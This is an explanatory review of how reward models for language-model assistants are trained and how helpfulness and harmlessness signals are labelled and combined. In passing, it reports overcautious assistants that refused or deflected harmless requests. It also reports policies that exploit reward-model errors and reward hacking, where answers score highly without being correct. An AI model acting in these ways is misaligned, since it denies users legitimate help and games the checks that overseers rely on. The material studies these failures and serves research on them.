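Training on both kinds of data largely solved this problem, especially in large models. Weighting errors on the red-teaming data ten times as heavily as errors on the helpfulness data, instead of equally, reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). Bai and colleagues suggest that the mixed model may first identify the kind of conversation and then apply the matching standard. Although Anthropic collected the two kinds of judgment separately, the model returns a single score that combines them.

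Assistants trained on that number could become evasive. Earlier in the project, many gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Simply refusing was probably enough to score very highly on a red-teaming prompt, and it is much easier to learn than being useful. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

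Anthropic traced part of the model's evasiveness to what it had asked workers to do in red-teaming. They picked the more harmful reply and continued from it, so the data showed the model many things to avoid but few good ways to handle a dangerous request, such as explaining why it was dangerous and trying to talk the person out of it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the evasiveness. Anthropic also planned to have workers pick the best reply in future red-teaming, although in early trials some workers got confused when they had to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful reply.

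Because the conversations were separate, nobody judged the same reply on both criteria. The worse-than-chance result shows how a reward model performs when it applies one standard to prompts written for the other, but not how often the more helpful of two replies is also the more harmful one.

### Two rankings of the same answers

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness on the same answers. They took red-teaming questions, many of them from Anthropic's collection, and generated several answers to each with a small language model, Alpaca-7B. More than 70 annotators first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each question twice,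 once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Ji and colleagues define helpfulness by the quality, clarity and relevance of the information, regardless of what someone might do with it. By that definition, detailed instructions for making methamphetamine are both helpful and extremely harmful. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must rank above every harmful one.

The larger of the two releases contains 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct answers, plus 361,903 comparisons for each criterion. Annotators agreed on 82% of the safety labels, but on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons. If they had guessed, they would have agreed about 50% of the time in all three cases, so people found it much easier to judge whether an answer was dangerous than which of two answers was more dangerous.

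*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this labelling method to train two separate models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns helpfulness through the usual Bradley-Terry formula, and a cost model predicts harm.

The cost model needs something that the Bradley-Terry formula lacks, which is a meaningful zero. A ranking can show that one answer is worse than another without showing whether either is safe. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safety labels to the training penalty. Write $C_1$ for the cost of the more harmful answer and $C_2$ for that of the less harmful one. Let $s$ be +1 for an answer that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one that they labelled safe, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function. The penalty for one pair is

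$$-\ln\sigma(C_1 - C_2) - \ln\sigma(s_1 C_1) - \ln\sigma(s_2 C_2)$$

The first term rewards the model for ranking the answers correctly. The other two reward it for giving harmful answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. Suppose the model ranks two answers correctly, with costs of 3 and 1. The penalty is 0.49 if both answers are harmful. If both are safe, it rises to 4.49, and training pushes both costs below zero.

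In the first of three rounds of training, the reward model matched the annotators' choice in 78% of helpfulness comparisons on test data, and the cost model matched it in 74% of harmlessness comparisons. The cost model also put 96% of answers on the correct side of zero, but this fell to about 85% in the later rounds. Dai and colleagues then trained the assistant to maximise reward while keeping average cost under a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on their separate labels and seeks a formal guarantee that the trained assistant respects such a limit.

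The clearest evidence for asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately comes from Dai and colleagues, who had the first round of answers labelled again with one overall preference for each pair. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the overall preference. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones.

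One of their examples suggests why. In reply to "How to become a serial killer", one answer complies in full and another refuses and mentions the legal risks. Annotators can agree that the first is more helpful, by the narrow definition they were given, and that the second is safer. If they are asked for an overall preference instead, each has to decide individually how much weight to give safety.

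Asking people to judge each quality separately doesn't guarantee that they will agree. Agreement on the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings in BeaverTails was about the same as agreement on overall preference in the later experiment. The figures are not directly comparable because the answers being judged were different, but they show that two people can read the same definition of one criterion and still disagree on a large share of comparisons.

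### Numerical ratings of five attributes

A comparison doesn't record whether an answer won narrowly or easily, or whether both answers were poor. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at the chip company Nvidia instead had people rate two answers to each of 10,681 prompts, scoring each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more did so if the helpfulness ratings differed widely. About 1,000 people in the United States took part.

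Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of answers that received $i$ from one rater and $j$ from another, and let $E_{ij}$ be the share we would expect if the two raters' scores were unrelated. Then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

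A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. A four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
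| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Agreement improved partly because the guidelines became clearer, for instance on how to rate an answer when the prompt is unclear, and partly because Nvidia and its contractor discarded ratings. They kept the three ratings that agreed best, dropped raters who were often out of line with others, and finally removed prompts on which the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. About half of the annotations were left out of the final dataset. The final kappas therefore overstate how well people agree about AI answers in general, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement reflects personal preference rather than carelessness.

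The figure for coherence is low because nearly every answer was coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. When the answers barely differ, even small disagreements between raters make up most of the variation.

Nvidia's reward model reads an answer once and produces five numbers, one for each attribute. Wang and colleagues see two advantages over training on comparisons. First, a model trained on comparisons may mistake length for quality, but one that predicts verbosity separately can, in principle, learn to tell them apart. Second, ratings use a fixed scale, so a 4 on one prompt should mean a better answer than a 2 on another, whereas the Bradley-Terry scores learned from comparisons can't be compared across prompts.

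### The halo effect

Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so they share about 89% of their variation. Wang and colleagues think this is because almost all the answers were coherent, so whether an answer was helpful depended on its factual accuracy. Another possible explanation is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences each separate rating. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on physique, intelligence and leadership were too closely correlated to be believable.

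The agreement figures offer a rough test. Random error limits how strongly two sets of ratings can correlate, even if the qualities behind them are identical. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the correlation can't exceed the geometric mean of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of variation that is not error. This version of kappa approximates the reliability of a single rater, which here is about 0.79 for both attributes. The average of three raters is more reliable, and the standard formula gives

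$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92$$

The observed correlation is above even this higher ceiling. If these assumptions hold, some errors must be common to both attributes, so people who overrated an answer's correctness also tended to overrate its helpfulness.

A halo effect would produce that pattern, but so would sensible reasoning from a mistaken belief. A rater who believes a false date will mark an answer containing it as correct and then, reasonably, as helpful. In both cases the helpfulness and correctness ratings share an error, and averaging them will not remove it.

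A simple model shows how far separate raters can help. Suppose a rating on criterion $c$ is the sum of four parts:

$$x_c = q_c + g + h + e_c$$

Here $q_c$ is the answer's true quality on that criterion, $g$ is an impression the answer makes on every rater, $h$ is an impression particular to one rater, and $e_c$ is noise. Let all four parts be independent with a variance of 1, and let the true qualities on two criteria be unrelated. If the same person rates both criteria, the ratings share $g$ and $h$ and have a correlation of 0.5. If different people rate them, the ratings share only $g$, and the correlation drops to 0.25, which is still above the correct value of zero.

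The remaining error comes from the answer itself, because confident, fluent writing can impress everyone who reads it. When Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs of answers, its three most confident mistakes all involved one answer that candidly admitted ignorance and another that was thorough and sophisticated-sounding but misleading. In the worst mistake, the model strongly favoured a misleading answer that claimed there were 270 presidential electors in all (there are 538). A second panel of raters would not correct this if they also found the misleading answer impressive.

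The three datasets differ in how easily a rater's judgment of one quality could influence their judgment of another, known as the halo effect. Anthropic's workers judged only one criterion in each conversation, so their view of an answer's helpfulness could not affect a harmlessness rating of the same answer. In BeaverTails, the same annotator ranked answers on both criteria and could see the safety labels while doing so. In HelpSteer2, each rater scored one answer on all five attributes before scoring the other.

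BeaverTails still shows little sign of a strong halo effect. The helpfulness scores from its reward model had no significant correlation with the safety labels, which suggests that annotators were able to call a dangerous answer helpful. A halo effect could still be present, because a real conflict between the criteria would lower the correlation while the halo effect raised it. Developers could check by having the same person rate both criteria for some answers and different people rate them for others. The difference between the two correlations would estimate the part of the halo effect that comes from individual raters. This would cost more because more people would have to read each answer.

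### Whether finer labels produce better reward models

Ji and colleagues compared several ways of training Alpaca-7B on their data. They used GPT-4, a much larger language model from OpenAI, to judge how often each trained version beat the original:

| Judgments used in training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness | 85.6% | 82.6% |
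| 14 harm classifiers in place of the harmlessness ranking, using the highest probability | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| The same 14 classifiers, using the average probability | 69.4% | 59.1% |
| One overall ranking | 65.1% | 68.6% |

Separate rankings did far better than one overall ranking, but the labels may explain only part of the difference because the training procedures also differed. With separate rankings, the procedure adjusted the balance between the criteria during training. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a follow-up with more data, reports the same advantage for separate labels on Llama models, but it also changed both the labels and the training procedure.

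The 14 classifiers offer a more direct comparison, because they used the same procedure as the separate rankings. Each classifier estimated the probability that an answer fell into one category of harm. Together they gave the designers more detail about the type of harm than one ranking did, but the resulting assistants were worse on both criteria. The assistant that used the average was even worse on harmlessness than the one trained on a single overall ranking.

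Ji and colleagues think this is because the number of categories an answer falls under is a poor guide to how bad it is. An insult might count as hate speech, discrimination and unethical behaviour, while instructions for making a poison might fall under only one category. Annotators who rank two answers can take severity into account, which a yes-or-no label for each category does not record.

Nvidia's results also suggest that the number of criteria matters less than how carefully the data is collected. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on different datasets and tested the results on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 73.9% for the one trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. The model trained on the original HelpSteer dataset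 scored only 66.1%, although that dataset had the same five attributes as HelpSteer2. The original dataset had one rater per answer instead of three or more, and its answers came from an older model.

Wang and colleagues partly credit HelpSteer2's result to its attribute ratings, which contain more information than a simple preference. That is plausible, but the comparison changes the prompts, answers and raters along with the kind of label. A cleaner test would use the same answers and raters to train one reward model on five ratings and another on a single overall judgment.

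A better benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train an assistant on a score that gave the most weight to a separate signal for correctness, but the assistant's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%. Its score on a general test of helpfulness rose slightly. Another version, trained by a different method on pairs of responses that Nvidia had sorted by helpfulness alone, improved to 63.2% on TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because the training prompts included few multiple-choice questions.

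### Are helpfulness and harmlessness too vague to measure?

More ratings and better raters won't help much if the criteria are unclear. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) object to how AI companies use helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as criteria. In their view, Anthropic refused to take responsibility for an ethical question when it let crowdworkers interpret these terms. They argue that without a clear framework, the labels will be inconsistent and the ethical standard behind them will be diluted.

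Harmlessness receives the most detailed criticism. Choosing the less harmful of two answers can still mean choosing a harmful one. The criterion also doesn't specify whose harm counts, since an answer can help one person and harm another. Some harms arise from the way a whole society uses a system and can't be seen in any single answer. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also worry that training might reduce hate speech in Western settings while doing much less for people elsewhere.

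An assistant that is useful to fluent English speakers may be of little use to others. Helpfulness also conflicts with harmlessness, as in Anthropic's evasive assistants, and an overly cautious assistant can refuse innocent requests. Examples from Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues include a request for a story about a trans person and the question of how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, which means stopping a program.

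Separate labels make the conflict between the criteria visible, though they do not answer these objections. Suppose 100 annotators compare a detailed answer to a dangerous question with a refusal. All of them think the detailed answer is more helpful and the refusal is safer, and 60 of them care more about safety. If they give one overall preference, the result is 60 to 40, and a Bradley-Terry reward model will score the refusal only 0.41 higher. The same split could come from people choosing between two nearly identical answers. With separate labels, the result is 100 to 0 on each criterion, in opposite directions. The developer can then see that the annotators agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer but differ in their priorities, and has to choose a balance openly instead of inheriting one from the particular annotators hired.

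Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept part of this, writing that defining helpfulness independently of harm, as Ji and colleagues do, makes assessment more focused. But a narrow definition doesn't settle what harm is, and the 61% agreement on harmlessness suggests that annotators differed on it. Honesty is even harder to label, because a rater who sees only the text cannot tell whether a statement such as "I'm not sure" reflects how reliable the model's answer is or just which words commonly follow that kind of question.

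### Rubrics and AI judges

One response to vague criteria is to write down more precisely what counts. In rubric scoring, the developer breaks each criterion into specific questions, and a language model answers them for every candidate. For the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?", a rubric might include these:

| Question for the judge model | Criterion | Points for "yes" |
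|---|---|---|
| Does the answer warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure? | Accuracy | 3 |
| Does it explain that the risk depends on the type of tablet? | Accuracy | 1 |
| Does it name another painkiller to ask a pharmacist about? | Usefulness | 2 |
| Does it tell the person to stop taking the tablets? | Harmlessness | −5 |

An answer that gives the general warning and names an alternative, but does nothing else on the list, scores 3 out of 4 for accuracy, 2 out of 2 for usefulness and 0 for harmlessness, which means no deduction. The criteria stay separate until the developer decides how to combine them. Narrow questions should also reduce the halo effect, since a confident tone has little bearing on whether an answer mentions blood pressure.

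A rubric moves the difficult judgment from the rater to the person who writes the questions. An answer that invents a dangerous dose would lose no points under this rubric, because none of its questions cover doses. The points also have to reflect severity, or the total will have the same weakness as an average over the 14 categories in BeaverTails.

Early AI judges were given broader questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human judgments for helpfulness and used a language model's judgments for harmlessness. The model was told to pick the less harmful reply and to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that these virtues can conflict and that a polite reply can still do harm. One judge in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) was given a slightly more specific prompt.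 It had to answer yes or no on whether a response was harmful, considering offence, discrimination, help with dangerous or illegal acts, and careless advice on sensitive matters. A rubric would make each of these a separate question.

Low cost is a large part of the appeal of using language models as judges. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that having a language model rank answers is ten times cheaper than paying people to do it. How well such a judge can replace people depends on the criterion. Dai and colleagues had both GPT-4 and human evaluators compare their final assistant with the original Alpaca-7B, and described the two sets of results as almost consistent. Both showed large improvements in helpfulness and harmlessness. The reported scores imply that the new assistant would win 82% of comparisons on harmlessness when GPT-4 judges and 80% when people do. The gap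 is larger on helpfulness, where the figures are 80% and 89%.

Using a separate prompt for each criterion prevents one rating from directly influencing the next, just as giving human raters separate tasks does, but it doesn't make the ratings independent. If one model gives all the ratings, a mistake it learned about ibuprofen, for example, can affect its ratings of accuracy, usefulness and harm. Using different models may help, unless they learned the same mistake from similar training data.

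*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) combines an AI judge with Nvidia's older human ratings. The judge's prompt contains the definition of one attribute and a few examples, and the language model predicts a score for that attribute. The system collects the scores into a profile for each answer and picks the answer whose profile is closest to a target. The distance is the ordinary straight-line one, extended to several dimensions:

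$$d = \sqrt{\sum_c (s_c - t_c)^2}$$

where $s_c$ is the answer's score on attribute $c$ and $t_c$ is the target. HelpSteer2's ratings make it possible to test many different targets on the same answers.

Suppose two answers both score 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The short one scores 1 for both complexity and verbosity, and the long one scores 3 for both. A reader in a hurry might set targets of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which puts the short answer at a distance of 1 and the long one at 3.6. A reader who wants a full explanation might set 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4, which reverses the two distances. A reward model that gives each answer one fixed score would rank the same answer higher for both readers.

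## Combining the signals into one score

Separate scores for each criterion don't determine which item a recommender should put at the top of the feed, or which answers reinforcement learning should make more likely. Developers therefore need an aggregation rule, a formula that turns several signals into one score.

Two invented answers to the same question show how much the rule for combining scores matters. One reward model scores them for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, with zero meaning "just acceptable" on each scale. Answer A is detailed but risky, and scores 4 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. Answer B is more cautious and scores 1 on both.

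| Aggregation rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 1 | A |
| Minimum | −1 | 1 | B |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −1.33 | −0.63 | B |
| Most helpful answer with harmlessness of at least 0 | excluded | 1 | B |

### Weighted sums

The most common rule is a weighted sum of the signals $s_i$, $S = \sum_i w_i s_i$, which X uses to rank posts. It fixes the trade-off between signals, so a point of helpfulness always offsets the same loss of harmlessness, however dangerous the answer already is. An answer with 40 for helpfulness and −30 for harmlessness has a mean of 5 and scores higher than both A and B. A policy can therefore raise its total by inflating one signal without improving on anything else.

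If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, A scores $5w - 1$ and B always scores 1, so A scores higher whenever $w$ is above 0.4. A policy trained hard enough would learn to give answers like A when $w$ is 0.41 and answers like B when it is 0.39. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier findings that a small change in weights can lead to a qualitatively different best policy.

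Some reasonable compromises never get the highest score, whatever the weight. Suppose answer C scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. It is safer than A and more helpful than B, so it belongs to the Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. Its weighted score is $2w$, which is below B's when $w$ is under 0.4, below A's when $w$ is over 0.4, and below both at exactly 0.4.

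### The minimum

Taking the lowest signal, $S = \min_i s_i$, prevents a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another. B wins because its lowest score is 1 and A's is −1.

With the minimum, a single mistakenly low score determines the total. If a harmlessness model misreads a question about how to "kill" a Linux process and scores a good answer at −3, the answer gets −3 however helpful it is. The minimum also rewards a policy only for improving its weakest score, so raising B's helpfulness from 1 to 10 would leave its total at 1.

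The Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, so a harmlessness model could just as well give A 9 and B 11. A weighted sum would still rank the answers the same way, because both gain the same amount. Ranking by the minimum would now put A first, since its lowest score would be 4. The minimum is meaningful only if the developer has fixed a zero point for each signal, as Dai and colleagues did for their cost model with safety labels.

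### Adding log-sigmoids

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, fix the zero point with a reference answer. (They are a different group from the one behind HelpSteer2.) For each criterion, the developer chooses a reference that counts as good enough, such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that people would prefer a new answer to the reference on that criterion. If the judgments on different criteria are independent for a given prompt and answer, the product of these probabilities is the chance that the answer is good on all of them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

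$$u = \sum_i \ln \sigma\left(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's score on criterion $i$, $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If both reference scores are zero, A has a 98% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 27% chance on harmlessness, which gives a 26% chance of being good on both. B has a 73% chance on each and a 53% chance on both. The logarithms of 26% and 53% are about −1.33 and −0.63.

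No term can rise above zero, so even unlimited helpfulness would raise A only to −1.31, still well below B. When a score is below the reference, its term falls by almost as much as the score does, so a very harmful answer still does worse than a slightly harmful one.

The flattening at the top also limits how far a policy can exploit small errors in a reward model. Suppose two answers have a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. With an ordinary KL penalty, training on the raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by about ten, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

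Wang and colleagues compared the log-sigmoid sum with a weighted sum, using reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For the weighted sum, they tried nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best result. An answer counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both criteria. The log-sigmoid sum won more often, both in best-of-K with K up to 191 and in reinforcement learning. It was already ahead when the policy had moved little from its starting point, which they attribute to rewarding answers that pass on both criteria. The gap grew much larger under heavy optimisation, where the weighted sum suffered from over-optimisation. However, the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors the policies exploited.

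The rule uses references instead of weights to set how much each signal counts. If the developer raises the helpfulness reference from 0 to 3, A scores −1.63 and B scores −2.44, so A ranks higher. In training on helpfulness alone, applying the rule without references gave worse results than using raw scores.

The formula's other weak point is that it assumes the signals are independent. A halo effect violates this assumption, and so does measuring almost the same quality twice. If helpfulness and correctness nearly always agree, an answer with a 70% chance of passing each has close to a 70% chance of passing both, but the formula gives 49%.

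### Constraints

A developer can also set a minimum score for one criterion and maximise another. If every answer must score at least 0 for harmlessness, answer A is ruled out. Answer C, which no weighted sum would choose, then beats B because it meets the minimum and is more helpful.

Dai and colleagues started from a rule of this kind in Safe RLHF, with cost as the opposite of harmlessness. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that every possible answer would stay within the limit, so they limited the average cost instead. With $R$ for reward, $C$ for cost and $d$ for an adjustable margin, training solves

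$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] + d\right)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight that the training procedure adjusts automatically. It raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is over the limit, so that harm counts for more, and lowers $\lambda$ when the policy is safely under the limit, so that helpfulness counts for more.

With $d = 0$ and a policy that can choose only A or B, A is worth $4 - \lambda$ and B is worth $1 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, so the policy learns to give A more often. This pushes the average cost over the limit, which raises $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ passes 1.5, B is worth more than A. The best policy under this constraint gives each answer half the time. Its average helpfulness is 2.5, compared with 1 for always giving B. Its average harmlessness is exactly 0, so it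 satisfies the limit even though half of the people who ask get a dangerous answer.

A stricter margin makes harmful answers rarer. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The constraint alone doesn't explain the drop, because each round also added new human judgments, and the later rounds added prompts from red-teaming.

To isolate the effect of the changing weight, Dai and colleagues trained policies on reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, using seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. Multiples of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the assistant less than the changing weight did, according to GPT-4's comparisons.

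### Weights that depend on the prompt

Harmlessness matters more in an answer about medicines than in one about bread. The reward model ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), therefore weights its scores differently depending on the prompt. According to *reward-lens* (2026), one layer produces 19 scores for an answer, and a small "gating" network uses the prompt to produce 19 weights that add up to one. The model then corrects the scores for known biases before returning a single number. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench.

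If the gating network gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 for a question about bread, an answer with A's scores gets a combined score of 3 and is preferred to one with B's scores, which gets 1. For a question about medicines, the weight might be 0.2. A's scores would then combine to 0 and B's to 1, so the answer with B's scores would be preferred.

For any one prompt, the gating network still produces a weighted sum, so a high score on one signal can compensate for a low score on another. It can also fail in a new way, by choosing the wrong weights. If someone hides a dangerous request inside a story about a baker, the network may treat the prompt as harmless and give harmlessness little weight. The model is also harder to inspect because the weights change from prompt to prompt.

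### Weights learned from overall judgments

A developer can ask people to score each criterion and also give an overall judgment, then fit a formula that predicts the overall judgment from the scores, rather than choosing the weights by hand. The usual method is linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that predicts the overall judgment with the smallest squared error.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, show how poorly a weighted sum can fit evaluators' preferences. Suppose evaluators give 1 to an answer that passes on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and 0 to every other answer. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting weighted sum gives 0.75 to an answer that passes both, 0.25 to an answer that passes only one, and −0.25 to an answer that passes neither. A helpful but harmful answer therefore gets 0.25, although evaluators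 gave it 0. Kitch and Shah prove that for some preferences the error of any linear model is, up to a constant factor, as large as that of random guessing. They also cite a study of kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

Their own method assumes only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. It stays close to a weighted sum unless the data support something more complicated, and it uses held-out judgments to set how close. On hotel reviews from Tripadvisor, it reduced the estimated error in the fitted preferences by up to 69% compared with linear regression. Predictions of individual ratings improved only modestly because the ratings were so noisy. Assuming that a higher score never hurts also rules out some useful criteria, such as verbosity, one of HelpSteer2's attributes, which can be too low or too high.

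Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, combined ten AI judges, each with its own rubric. For the overall judgments, they had a language model play 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. They compared methods by the share of variation in these simulated ratings that each could explain:

| Method | Variation explained |
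|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35.3% |
| Mean of ten judges | 49.8% |
| The same mean, rescaled to fit the ratings | 54.4% |
| Sum of ten learned curves, one per judge | 57.5% |
| Small neural network | 57.8% |

Using ten judges instead of one brought most of the gain. Putting the plain mean on the right scale accounted for more than half of the remaining improvement. When the researchers distorted the judges' scales, for instance by making their scores too generous, the plain mean lost up to 40% of its accuracy, while the learned methods lost less.

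Harmlessness was among the criteria that contributed least to the learned formula. This is weak evidence that people don't care about harm, both because the raters were simulated and because Sprejer and colleagues ranked the judges by statistical significance, which depends partly on how much the scores vary. If few answers in a dataset are dangerous, a harmlessness score will explain little of the variation, even if everyone would reject the dangerous answers. A developer who dropped the signal for that reason would not have it when a policy began to produce such answers.

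### Scale as a hidden weight

Ranking A and B by their mean scores treats a point of helpfulness as equal to a point of harmlessness, but the two reward models are not guaranteed to use comparable scales. If the harmlessness model used a scale twice as wide, A would score 4 and −2, and B would score 1 and 2. B would then have the higher mean, 1.5 to 1, even though the weights and the human judgments were the same. Doubling the scale has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the weight. The constraint would still exclude A, because its limit is zero and doubling the scale does not change that.

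Reward models differ in scale for reasons that have little to do with how important each criterion is. When annotators disagree more about a criterion, a Bradley-Terry model learns smaller differences between answers, so the criterion counts for less in an unweighted sum. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a language model to turn music into computer programs, warns that signals with high variance can dominate the total even when the designers give the other signals substantial weights.

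The usual correction is to normalise each signal by subtracting its mean $\mu_i$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

If both signals average zero over a large sample of answers, with standard deviations of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, A's normalised scores are 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and B's are 0.5 and 1. B then has the higher mean, 0.75 to A's 0.5. Normalising replaces an accidental weighting of the two signals with a deliberate one, in which one standard deviation of helpfulness counts as much as one of harmlessness. The weighting still depends on the sample, because adding many dangerous answers would widen the spread of harmlessness scores and make each point of harmlessness count for less.

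### Normalising each reward during training

The order of combining and normalising the scores also matters. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes a group of answers to each prompt. Training then normalises each answer's total score within the group. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely that answer becomes.

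Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) point out in *GDPO* that normalising the total within a group discards information when the total combines several signals. In a group of two answers scored on two pass-or-fail tests, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 if one answer fails both tests and the other passes one. They are the same if the other answer passes both. GDPO, their method, normalises each signal within the group before adding them, then rescales the sums over the whole training batch. Before the rescaling, the advantages are ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so training pushes the model more strongly towards an answer that passes both tests.

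GDPO loses different information. In a group of two, the better answer on each signal gets 0.71 and the worse one gets −0.71, whether the difference is large or tiny. In the pair A and B, A gets 0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for harmlessness, and B gets the reverse. With equal weights, both totals are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Larger groups preserve more of the relative distances, but two exactly opposed signals still cancel.

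In the experiments, most of the signals came from programs that checked, for example, whether an answer was correct or too long. On a test of using software tools, a small model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO, and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO cut the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5% with little loss of accuracy. Its advantage was smaller in programming with three signals. Models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and overlong answers. Others have since adopted GDPO, for example to train a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel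 Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

Even after normalising, the weights had less effect than intended. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1. The share of overlong answers barely changed at 0.75 or 0.5, and fell clearly only at 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving a hard problem, so the policy learned it first almost regardless of the weights.

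A conditional reward, which gave the policy the point for length only if its answer was also correct, worked better. With GDPO, it raised the AIME accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight had a steadier effect with this reward. Similarly, a rule that counts helpfulness only when harmlessness is at least 0 would give answer A a total of −1 and answer B a total of 2.

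### When the total rises and the answers get worse

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, argue that adding signals together can create a loophole even when each signal is valid. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics using three equally weighted signals, each scored from 0 to 1, for accuracy, correct format and staying within a length limit.

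Suppose an answer earns one point each for being correct, being in the right format and being short enough, and training uses only the total. A correct answer that is too long and in the wrong format, (1, 0, 0), scores 1. A wrong answer that is too long but in the right format, (0, 1, 0), also scores 1, so training treats the two alike. A wrong answer that is short enough and in the right format, (0, 1, 1), scores 2, more than the correct one.

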